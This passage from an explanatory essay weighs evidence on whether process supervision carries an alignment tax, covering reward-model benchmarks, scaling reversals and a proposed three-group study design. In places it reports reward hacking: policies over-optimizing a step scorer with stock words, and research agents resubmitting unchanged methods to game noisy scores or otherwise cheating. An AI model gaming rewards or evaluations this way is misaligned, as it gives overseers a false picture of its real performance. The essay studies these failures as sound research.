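*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) found a large advantage for process supervision outside pure mathematics. The benchmark's 485 questions require a model to combine tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. The researchers trained an outcome reward model (ORM) and a process reward model (PRM) from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trying five learning rates for each. GPT-4o provided the labels for both by correcting the steps of a smaller model's attempts.

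Each reward model then picked one of 30 attempts at every question. On attempts from the ordinary Llama model, the PRM picked a correct one 42.7% of the time and the ORM 23.9%, a tax of −18.8 points. On attempts from a version of Llama fine-tuned on corrected attempts, the PRM scored 60.3%, about 11 points more than the ORM. The PRM also led at all four training set sizes, and its lead was largest on questions that took nine or more steps.

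The lead depends on an unusual rule for combining step scores. Nath and colleagues scored each attempt by its highest-scoring step. With the fine-tuned model's attempts, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.7% when they averaged the step scores, 23.7% when they took the lowest and 23.1% when they multiplied them. The ORM scored about 49% on the same attempts, so the tax is about −11 points when the highest step score is used and +23 or more under each of the other rules. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, switching between four such rules changed the discriminative PRM's score by at most 2.5 points when it chose among 16 solutions.

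Luck can't explain a difference of 35 points, and tuning on separate validation questions would almost certainly have selected the same rule. But judging an attempt by its highest-scoring step changes what the result means for safety, because an attempt with one excellent step and six bad ones can beat an attempt with seven sound steps. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest and average scores penalize an attempt for a mistake even if the model later recovers, while the highest score usually comes from a late step, and late steps are a better sign of success. Their best PRM therefore worked somewhat like an ORM that predicts the outcome from most of the attempt.

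The outcome baseline in ToolComp also had unusual labels. By the paper's description, the ORM learned to prefer GPT-4o's corrected version of an attempt to the original, with no check of whether the original had reached the right answer. The researchers had kept only training questions on which four strong models agreed, so they could have graded every attempt against the agreed answer. ToolComp shows that step-level training can help well beyond mathematics, but an ORM trained on graded answers might have come closer to the step-trained model.

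### How the metric can change the sign

The way researchers score an answer can reverse a ranking. Nath and colleagues graded 16 models on ToolComp twice, once with a language model that judged the content of the answer and once with a program that required an exact match. Cohere's Command R+ beat Llama 3.1 8B by 26.1% to 12.8% when the language model graded, but under exact matching it scored 0% and Llama scored 11.8%. Neither model is a safer version of the other, but a training method that changes how a model formats its answers could gain or lose just as much from the choice of scoring method.

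The number of attempts allowed per question can also change which model scores higher. In Lee and colleagues' results for MMLU-Pro, Gemma-2-9B answered 52.4% of the questions correctly with one attempt, and SmolLM3-3B answered 40.4%. Another common metric is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With 16 attempts, it was 73.2% for Gemma and 83.8% for SmolLM3, so Gemma's 12-point lead became a deficit of more than 10 points. Similarly, a training method that made a model's answers more uniform could have a negative alignment tax at one attempt and a positive one at 16.

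Success in any of k attempts is a poor metric for multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random among ten options would be right at least once in 16 tries with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81.5%

which is higher than Gemma's score. The metric is more useful for tasks like programming, where a developer can run tests and keep whichever attempt passes. It can't rank two reward models at all, because both choose from the same attempts, but best-of-N can.

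For a safety claim, the most important choice is whether to score answers or reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues measured separately. Lee and colleagues looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain at least one wrong step but end in the right answer. They describe these as cases where a model recovered from a mistake, and count a reward model as wrong if it rejects one. The process reward models did particularly badly by this standard, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones.

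But these solutions can also include lucky guesses and errors that cancel out, which process supervision is supposed to reject. If Lee and colleagues had scored the same judgments against the human step labels, every rejection would have counted as correct, because each of these solutions contains a wrong step. The PRMs would then have beaten the ORMs, and the sign of the tax would have changed without any change in the models. A developer who wants to accept honest recoveries and reject lucky guesses would need labels that distinguish the two, because neither score does.

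### What a small fixed capability suite can show

A team that fixes its benchmarks before seeing any results can't choose the flattering ones afterwards. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a fixed suite of three capability tests. In the study, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief), in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each failure, according to the PDF version.

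Each trained model took MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's. Two such intervals separate only when the measured loss exceeds about

1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. As an invented example, take a benchmark with 500 questions and scores near 60%. Each standard error is about 2.2 points, so a model could lose 8 points and still pass.

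This rule is reasonable for screening many methods because it rarely rejects a harmless one by chance. Passing it supports the claim of "no large loss on these three tests", but not "no loss", let alone "a gain". The online version of the study says that the methods worked "while largely preserving general capability", which fits the rule better than the abstract of the PDF, where "largely" is left out.

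Testing many methods makes it more likely that a damaging one passes the screen. Suppose a method does damage and has a 30% chance of passing. If the agents submit ten variants with the same chance, and the results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes. The agents then keep the passing method with the best safety score, which may be one that passed by luck.

Even a clear improvement on all three tests would not establish a negative tax, because the baseline is the untrained model, not a control. The suite also doesn't test programming, tool use or long tasks. Few of its questions sound dangerous, so a model that had learned to refuse too many harmless requests could still pass. If a starting model already scores 97% on GSM8K, that test can show a large loss but no gain above 3 percentage points.

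A fixed suite doesn't prevent selection among methods either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best safety score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score. The researchers found and excluded this and other kinds of cheating, which together affected 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs.

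To guard against such selection, one safety benchmark per failure was hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. But when the agents optimized for only one visible benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Improvement on a single safety benchmark would therefore have been poor evidence that a method had fixed the underlying failure.

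### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety benchmarks partly measure general capability. A simple model of such a benchmark is

safety score = a + b × capability + u

where a and b are constants and u is the part of the score that capability doesn't predict. Suppose b is 0.8 and further training raises capability by 5 points. The safety score then rises by 4 points even if u stays the same. On a chart, alignment and capability seem to improve together, which looks like a negative tax, although the training may have included no safety technique at all.

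*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of language models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and with training compute. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

ToolComp is a smaller example, although Nath and colleagues don't present it as a safety benchmark. They asked 16 models to tell a corrected step from a faulty one, and compared the results with how often the same models answered the questions correctly. The correlation was 0.63, so the two scores share about 40% of their variance. A new model that is better at spotting bad steps may simply be more capable.

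A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. If more capable models invent fewer facts, their users benefit whatever the cause. A particular training method could also raise the safety score without changing capability, even if the two correlate across models. But a claim of a negative alignment tax needs evidence that the safety component of the method produced the gains in both safety and capability. Comparing the trained model with a control of equal capability would isolate the part of the safety gain that capability doesn't explain.

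The pass-or-fail rule of Chen and colleagues rejects methods that reduce capability but accepts any that raise it, so it can't show whether a safety gain came from the method itself or from higher capability. In their study, a large rise in capability is unlikely to explain the safety gains, since each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. In a training run that lasts weeks, the same rule would leave both explanations possible.

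## Small models and short training runs

Many tests of checkable methods use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and train them for hours rather than weeks. A developer planning a large system needs to know the tax at that system's scale, and the tax may change with scale. The error E(scale) is the tax at the tested scale minus the tax at the scale the claim is about. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. Some costs of safety training seem unrelated to size. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often models refuse sensitive survey questions than harmless ones, and found no significant correlation between this difference and parameter count across 17 models.

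### Two curves that cross

Suppose two methods have these error rates, in percent, where C is training compute in multiples of a small pilot run:

checkable method: 30 × C^(−0.10)

baseline: 40 × C^(−0.15)

The curves are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Compute, C | Error of checkable method | Error of baseline | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 40.0% | −10.0 points |
| 10 | 23.8% | 28.3% | −4.5 points |
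| 100 | 18.9% | 20.0% | −1.1 points |
| 315 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 14.2% | +0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 11.9% | 10.0% | +1.9 points |

The checkable method starts with fewer errors, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts its errors by 21% and the baseline's by 29%. The curves meet where C^0.05 = 40/30, so C = (4/3)^20 ≈ 315. A team that ran only the pilot would report a tax of −10 points, but the method's tax at C = 10,000 is about +2 points, so E(scale) is about −12 points.

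A second run at C = 10 would have shown that the checkable method's advantage shrinks with more compute. The method makes 75% as many errors as the baseline at C = 1 and 84% as many at C = 10. This ratio is more informative than the lead in points, which would shrink even if both methods' errors fell by the same proportion.

Predicting where the curves cross is much harder than seeing that they converge. If the baseline's exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the crossing would move from 315 to about 1,330 times the pilot's compute. But at C = 10, the two exponents give error rates only 0.7 points apart, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could hide.

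### Reinforcement learning methods that change places

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for such crossings in real training runs. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems with program-checked answers. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve to the results:

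R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct attempts after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Methods with a low C_mid look good early but can also have a low ceiling.

| Training setup | Half of the gain after | Ceiling |
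|---|---|---|
| Standard: outputs up to 14,000 tokens, batch size 768 | 2,542 GPU-hours | 61.0% |
| Outputs up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 GPU-hours | 64.5% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 GPU-hours | 64.5% |

Khatri and colleagues ran their first round of experiments for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000, the fitted curves put the standard setup, with its shorter output limit, at 70% of its eventual gain and the longer limit at only 12%, so a team that stopped there would have chosen the shorter limit. If the model started with 20% to 40% of attempts correct, the curves cross at roughly 30,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. The longer limit's final advantage is 3.5 points, more than the 2-point margin of error the researchers estimated from three repeated runs.

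A short run can also end before training becomes unstable. The researchers' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's outputs were hitting the length limit. A recipe based on DeepSeek's lasted until about 6,000 GPU-hours. A pilot of 3,000 GPU-hours would have shown no sign of either problem.

Early results predicted later ones well when training was stable. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the model's scores up to 100,000. Another set of experiments reversed one design choice at a time in the best recipe. The ceiling on the model's score stayed within the margin of error, so most of these choices affected how fast the model learned. A short pilot run would therefore not have picked a method with a much worse final score.

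These forecasts covered a two- or threefold increase in compute, far less than the 315-fold increase in the invented example. They also depended on the type of curve the researchers fitted. When they fitted an ordinary power law to the same large run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the actual scores leveled off near 65%.

Khatri and colleagues show that the ranking of two training methods can reverse. They didn't test whether this happens with process supervision, because they rewarded only final answers and left step-level rewards to future work.

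### How often small models pick the right winner

Small-model results can reverse at larger scale, but such reversals may be rare. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) studied a different question from the alignment tax. They measured how often comparisons between small models misidentify the better of two text collections for pretraining. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections, using three random seeds, and compared each small-scale decision with the result at 1 billion parameters.

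Ranking the 25 collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs. About 60 predictions were therefore wrong, compared with 150 expected from coin flips. Each small model needed about 2% of the compute of a large one, because training tokens grew in proportion to parameters. For the same compute, eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than ranking the collections at one size.

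Some of the wrong decisions may have involved no real reversal. Scores at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds by up to 2 points (one standard deviation). At that level, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of

√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

so the "right" winner of a close pair is itself uncertain. Magnusson and colleagues report that the trends they observed often crossed, but that real crossings are hard to tell from noise.

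Reliability also varied with the test. Small models gave useful rankings for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models needed. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even the next-largest models were little better than chance. On two programming tests, small models scored too low to rank the collections by accuracy. Measuring the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer instead raised the share of right decisions from near chance to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests, including GSM8K, which is a problem for negative-tax claims because many of them rely on mathematics results.

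The 80% figure is therefore a rough guide at best. It comes from pretraining data, not training methods, and from a less than sevenfold increase in model size, which is much smaller than the step from a 7-billion-parameter model to a leading commercial system.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace some wrong rankings of datasets to the training settings. Small-scale comparisons usually use the same settings for every dataset, while a team training a large model tunes them to the data it has chosen. Better experiments can remove this source of error. In one test with a 125-million-parameter model, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset.

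A simplified calculation for a single training step explains the reversal. With learning rate η, the error on held-out text (the validation loss) changes by about

−η × a + (η²/2) × b

where a measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and b measures the effect of curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 10, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 6. With η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 against 0.0087. With η = 0.1 the second does, by 0.06 against 0.05.

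Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend a very low learning rate for the small models. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95. Their evidence covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a very low rate might leave the model almost unchanged and hide problems that appear late in training.

### DeepSeek's decision against learned rewards

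The best-known negative report about process supervision at large scale comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with a program that rewarded correct final answers and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this training took 100,000 GPU-hours.

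DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, either outcome-based or process-based, for reasoning tasks. It had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained raises its reward without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the training.

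DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it gave them up partly because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

The first two reasons are specific to process supervision. Reward hacking also affects learned outcome rewards, so it is a reason to have a program check answers whenever possible. DeepSeek was explaining a design decision and didn't report a matched comparison of step and outcome rewards, so its experience doesn't show how either would have performed with equal tuning.

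DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a program can't easily check. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. A 400-step test could have missed this problem.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports a small positive tax for readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but the company kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning. The reward doesn't check whether any step is correct.

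### Training against a step scorer for too long

A process reward model (PRM) can be good at choosing among finished solutions and still be a poor reward for training. Best-of-N doesn't change the model that generates the solutions, so that model produces solutions that exploit the PRM's errors no more often than it did before. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more of whatever the PRM scores highly, including those solutions. The score then keeps rising after the quality it should measure has stopped improving, which researchers call over-optimization.

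Suppose that one solution in 10,000 uses a style of writing that a PRM wrongly gives a nearly perfect score. A best-of-16 sample has a 0.16% chance of including such a solution. If the model is instead trained against the PRM with 512 solutions per step, the number R1-Zero used, the style first appears after about 20 steps on average. If each later step multiplies the style's odds by 1.1, it makes up 58% of all solutions after 100 such steps. A best-of-16 test would have shown almost no sign of this problem.

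Even best-of-N can exploit a reward model if N is large enough. Lightman and colleagues' outcome-supervised reward model lost a little accuracy on easy problems as the number of samples grew.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, tested the danger in reinforcement learning by training two Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems. They used GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, which compares each solution's reward with the average for several solutions to the same problem. In one version, a program checked the answers, and in another, the only reward was the product of the step scores from a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Their method, VeriGate, uses the program's checks whenever a group of solutions contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from their results.

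| Source of the reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Using the PRM alone has a tax of almost 15 points for the smaller model and about 1 point for the larger. VeriGate has a tax of −3.0 points for the smaller model and −1.6 points for the larger. Both the damage from the PRM and the benefit of using it sparingly were smaller in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

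The paper's summary reports VeriGate's gains as about 20% and 12%. These figures average the relative gain on each benchmark, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on the AMC competition problems counts as an 83.5% gain. That benchmark accounts for more than two-thirds of the smaller model's 3-point gain. Dr. GRPO, an improved version of the baseline that also uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

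Agrawal and colleagues also plotted the rewards during training. When the PRM was the only reward, its score rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The flat accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because they chose problems that the model could not solve even after ordinary training, and no method improved much on them. A second PRM, not used in training, gives clearer evidence.

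| Trained with | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The model trained only on the PRM scored two and a half times as high as VeriGate on that PRM, but the two models gave almost the same number of correct answers. The second PRM scored VeriGate higher. The PRM-only model had apparently learned what one particular PRM rewards, and Agrawal and colleagues found that its solutions overused certain stock words.

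VeriGate offers a partial defence against tricks that raise step scores. It compares step scores within a group of solutions to one problem, so a trick earns nothing if it raises every score by the same amount or multiplies every score by the same factor. The VeriGate paper proves this, but the proof doesn't cover a trick that appears in only some of the solutions. The rare style in the invented example would still stand out from its group and earn a high reward.

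These results support DeepSeek's warning about using a PRM as the only reward, but they contradict a general rule against using one. Palandye and colleagues had also found higher accuracy with a process reward. However, their reward came from matching calculations to a reference solution, and the model's reasoning became less coherent. All of these models are much smaller than R1-Zero, so the experiments can't show whether a PRM used as a fallback would remain harmless over a run as long as DeepSeek's.

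### Would harder tasks raise or lower the tax?

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes grants that the alignment tax might be zero or negative today, because current systems aren't very good at working things out for themselves. But he expects it to become very large, perhaps prohibitive, for systems powerful enough to transform society.

The method he discusses, which he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, is broader than labeling the steps of a mathematical solution. An AI system thinks in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. An auditor sometimes judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and this judgment is the only training signal. Because the step's consequences never affect the reward, training can't reinforce a harmful action because it happened to work. The thinking between proposals can be completely unreadable.

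Byrnes first argues that the auditor lacks context. Suppose an AI system is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but only someone who knows the project well could tell. The auditor must also pick it out from thousands of similar-looking proposals that would achieve nothing. Byrnes thinks a good enough audit could require redoing much of the project.

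He also argues that the method handles uncertainty badly. If the system asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the auditor can't see whether it really is unsure. Training therefore rewards requests for information that looks useful to the auditor, which may not be the information the system needs. The method also discourages good actions whose reasons people can't follow. His example is move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

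The opposing view is that the advantage of process supervision should grow as tasks get longer, because credit assignment gets harder. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 5-step task 59% of the time but a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time. If it makes 16 attempts at the longer task, there is a 92% chance that all of them fail, in which case an outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. A step reward can still distinguish an attempt that failed at step 40 from one that failed at step 2.

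Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, their 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of a harder set. One pass of outcome training reduced these shares by only about two percentage points, leaving many problems on which step feedback could have helped. But the PRM's scores matched the correct answers much less well on the harder set, where the model most needed help, and many correct solutions there received low scores.

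Earlier results are just as mixed. The PRM's lead in ToolComp was largest on questions with nine or more steps, while Lee and colleagues found that PRMs became worse than ORMs at judging long solutions. Both studies used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not for training. R1-Zero's success is consistent with Byrnes's view, because DeepSeek left the content of the model's reasoning unconstrained, having hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit it. But the small loss DeepSeek found from enforcing one language is far smaller than the tax Byrnes predicts.

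Byrnes warns that his argument assumes an AI that learns by reinforcement and has an internal model of the world, somewhat like a human brain, and that it may not apply to language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers he didn't look hard enough to find.

The two predictions depend on different kinds of difficulty. Credit assignment matters more when a task is hard for the model to complete, and Byrnes's objections matter more when a step is hard for the auditor to judge. Harder mathematics problems are usually harder in both ways. An experiment could separate the two by changing one kind of difficulty at a time in long programming projects that hidden tests can grade at the end.

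| Change in the experiment | If credit assignment dominates | If Byrnes is right |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, each still easy to judge alone | The tax falls | Little change |
| More steps that make sense only in context | The tax still falls | The tax rises |
| Auditor gets more time and the full project history | Little change | The tax falls, but audits cost far more |
| More capable model, same auditor | The tax stays low on tasks the model often fails | The tax rises |

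Researchers could also take a model trained only on outcomes and measure what share of its successful attempts relied on a step that a careful auditor would have rejected. If that share stayed near zero as models improved, discouraging such steps through process supervision would do little to reduce performance. If it grew, and the rejected steps turned out to be sound, a negative tax measured on today's models would not reliably predict the tax on later ones.

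## A comparison design that would make the claim credible

A credible design starts by stating exactly which tasks, model sizes and compute budgets the result will cover, because every later choice depends on that scope. Tests on small models, for example, can't establish what the alignment tax is for larger ones.

"Process supervision has a negative alignment tax" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies a domain (mathematics problems with short answers), a scale (models of 2 to 32 billion parameters), a compute budget (enough to generate 16 solutions per problem) and an alternative (any other training that uses the same total resources). It also specifies whether the method trains the model that writes the answers or only helps choose among them.

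### Three groups instead of two

The comparison has three groups. The first is the baseline, which uses the strongest of the less safe methods available to developers today, at its best settings. The second uses the checkable method. The third is a control with the same extra resources as the checkable method, used only to improve capability. If the checkable method needed 2,000 hours of human labeling, the control's labelers could spend those hours writing worked solutions.

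A negative tax requires the checkable method to beat both the baseline and the control. A win over the baseline alone might come from the extra resources, and a win over the control alone might only reflect poor use of those resources in the control. Requiring both wins does not raise the chance of a false claim, because each win has to pass its own test.

In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) used a control to separate the effect of sound from the effect of switching models. When Lin sent questions about musical performances to a model that processes sound as well as pictures, accuracy was 15.1 points higher than with the usual vision model. The audio-visual model kept 92% of that gain when Lin silenced the soundtrack, so most of it came from switching models.

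### Resources that cannot all be equal

For each group, the study should list training compute, the compute used to make training data, the number and source of labels, hours of human work, help from stronger models, tuning trials, and inference compute including any verifier. Matching every item on this list is usually impossible. Suppose a PRM learns from 10,000 solutions of eight steps each, with a human label on every step:

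| What the study matches | ORM's training set | PRM's training set | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 10,000 solutions, 10,000 labels | 10,000 solutions, 80,000 labels | The PRM has eight times the labels |
| Labels | 80,000 solutions, 80,000 labels | 10,000 solutions, 80,000 labels | The ORM has eight times the training compute |

A researcher can run and report both comparisons. If the PRM wins both, the result doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If it wins only when the number of solutions is equal, step labels get more out of each solution, but they may not be the best use of a budget.

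The alternative is to convert everything into one price. If development costs D, producing an answer costs a, and the developer expects to sell N answers, then

price per answer = a + D/N

If each step label cost a hypothetical 50 cents, the PRM's labels would add $40,000 to D. That is 4 cents per answer over a million answers and 0.004 cents over a billion, so the same labels can be too expensive for a research group but a trivial expense for a large company. A paper that publishes a price should also report the quantities used to calculate it.

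Some comparisons should deliberately give the methods unequal resources. When a program can check final answers, outcome labels take almost no human effort, and a developer would use as many as help. Lightman and colleagues were therefore right to give their ORM far more solutions than their PRM. Limiting the ORM to the same number would have made the baseline weaker than it needs to be in practice. This reason doesn't apply in law or medicine when an expert has to grade the final answer too. A resource can also stay unequal because it is what the study is testing. Lin added transcripts to a model's prompts, which made them longer, and deliberately left the baseline's prompts short. In both cases, the study has to name the unequal resource, and its result applies to each method together with the resources it used.

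### Tuning by people who want the baseline to win

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes two rules for fair tuning in AlgoPerf, a benchmark for methods of training neural networks. A method either gets a small fixed number of tuning trials or does all its tuning "on the clock", as part of its measured training time. The fixed number is simpler for comparing alignment methods, but on-the-clock tuning is better when one method is much harder to tune, because the measured time then includes the extra work.

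Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal effort, because someone also has to choose which settings to try. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first AlgoPerf competition, where each team in the fixed-trial category chose the range of settings for its own method. The organizers then drew five settings from that range and repeated the process five times with new random seeds. An alignment study could copy this by giving the baseline and the control to a second team that gets credit if either one wins.

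*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared two versions of weight decay, a technique that pulls a network's weights toward zero during training. When both versions used the same setting, the newer one appeared to save a third of the compute (a factor of 1.52). When each used its own best setting, the factor fell to 1.03. About 90% of the apparent advantage had come from a shared setting that happened to suit the newer version.

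AI agents can now do much of this work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent two weeks adjusting how a small language model trains. They made about 10,000 runs, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But when the agents tried a new optimizer (the rule for updating a model's weights), they did not always retune the learning rate first, so they may have dropped good ideas too early. An agent monitoring the contest also listed one competitor's best result as 3,027 steps, although that competitor had already reached about 2,950. A study that uses agents for tuning should therefore keep its own record of the scores.

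### Scores against compute, at three sizes or more

Each group should run at several compute budgets, with settings chosen on validation problems at each one. On a chart of score against total compute, the vertical distance between the curves is the tax in points, and the horizontal distance is the extra compute one method needs to match the other. Inference compute has to include the verifier, as in the formula of Singhi and colleagues. If the curves cross, the claim should include the range of budgets in which the checkable method scores higher.

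The study should repeat this at three or more model sizes, with new tuning at each. In Xin's experiments, the direction of the trend depended on the tuning. As the model grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters (those used for each token), the lead at the shared setting shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, while the lead between tuned versions grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. A rule fitted to the two smaller sizes also missed the best settings at the largest. Using its prediction would have raised the older version's error by 0.0014 bits per byte, more than a quarter of the tuned lead. The trend is tentative, since both larger sizes had one run per setting and some of the best settings lay outside the tested range.

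Research on optimizers shows that some gains survive careful tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimizers and found that fair tuning removed most of the claimed advantages over AdamW, the standard optimizer. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a later optimizer kept a 20–30% speedup in the same setting, and that its lead grew with longer training.

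### Measuring whether people can check the work

A method that raises scores without making answers easier to check is a capability technique, whatever its designers intended. The study therefore has to measure checkability in all three groups. Readers could see one solution to each problem, without knowing which group it came from, and decide whether it is correct within a fixed time (Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds).

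Half of the solutions in every group should be wrong. Otherwise, a reader who accepts every solution from a model that is right 90% of the time would judge 90% of them correctly. Readers should also mark the first faulty step, to show whether they found the mistake or merely distrusted the answer. A weaker language model could replace the readers at lower cost, but only if it had no part in training, since a model can learn to satisfy a particular judge without becoming clearer to people.

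### How many problems

When two methods answer the same problems, most of the information comes from the problems that only one of them gets right. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for this purpose, compares the two counts. If d is the share of problems on which the methods disagree and g is the gain to detect, the study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

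problems. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size (80% power). For a 2-point gain and 15% disagreement,

n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,900

On 2,900 problems the methods would disagree about 435 times, and with a 2-point gain the checkable method would be right on roughly 247 of those and wrong on 188. If each method answered a separate set of problems and scored near 60%, each set would need about 9,400 problems to detect the same gain.

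Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the requirement, and doubling the disagreement doubles it. A pilot study can estimate the disagreement. The median was 12% across the 1,707 comparisons collected for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), most of them between a model and a compressed copy of itself. Models trained by different methods will probably disagree more, so 2,900 may be too few.

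Many familiar tests are much smaller. If the methods disagree on 15% of problems, a 500-problem test can reliably detect a gain of about 4.8 points. A 30-problem exam can't reliably detect any gain at that rate, because by the formula the gain would have to be about 18 points, and it can't exceed 15, the share of problems on which the methods disagree. *MedHELM* (2025) reports smallest detectable differences of 0.8 to 8.7 points on a dozen medical benchmarks. Lin found that the smallest detectable difference is 8 to 10 points for the 200-question subsets common in research on long videos. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the full 900 questions, 36% of them reversed the sign of the full result.

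Sampling more answers per question also helps if a model's answers vary. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Extra answers don't replace a larger test, because they don't reduce the random error from the choice of questions.

### Training runs vary as well

Training the same method again with a new random seed produces a different model with a different score. Thousands of test problems can measure two particular models very precisely and still not show which method is better. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs and each method has k runs, the standard error of the gain is roughly

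SE = √(d/n + 2σ²/k)

With 2,900 problems, 15% disagreement between methods and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, three runs per method give a standard error of 1.1 points. The smallest gain the study can reliably detect is therefore 3 points, not 2. With one run per method, the smallest detectable gain is 4.4 points. Adding problems reduces the error from sampling problems but not the variation between runs.

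The size of σ varies a lot. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied more between seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model than with any change to the data or training recipe.

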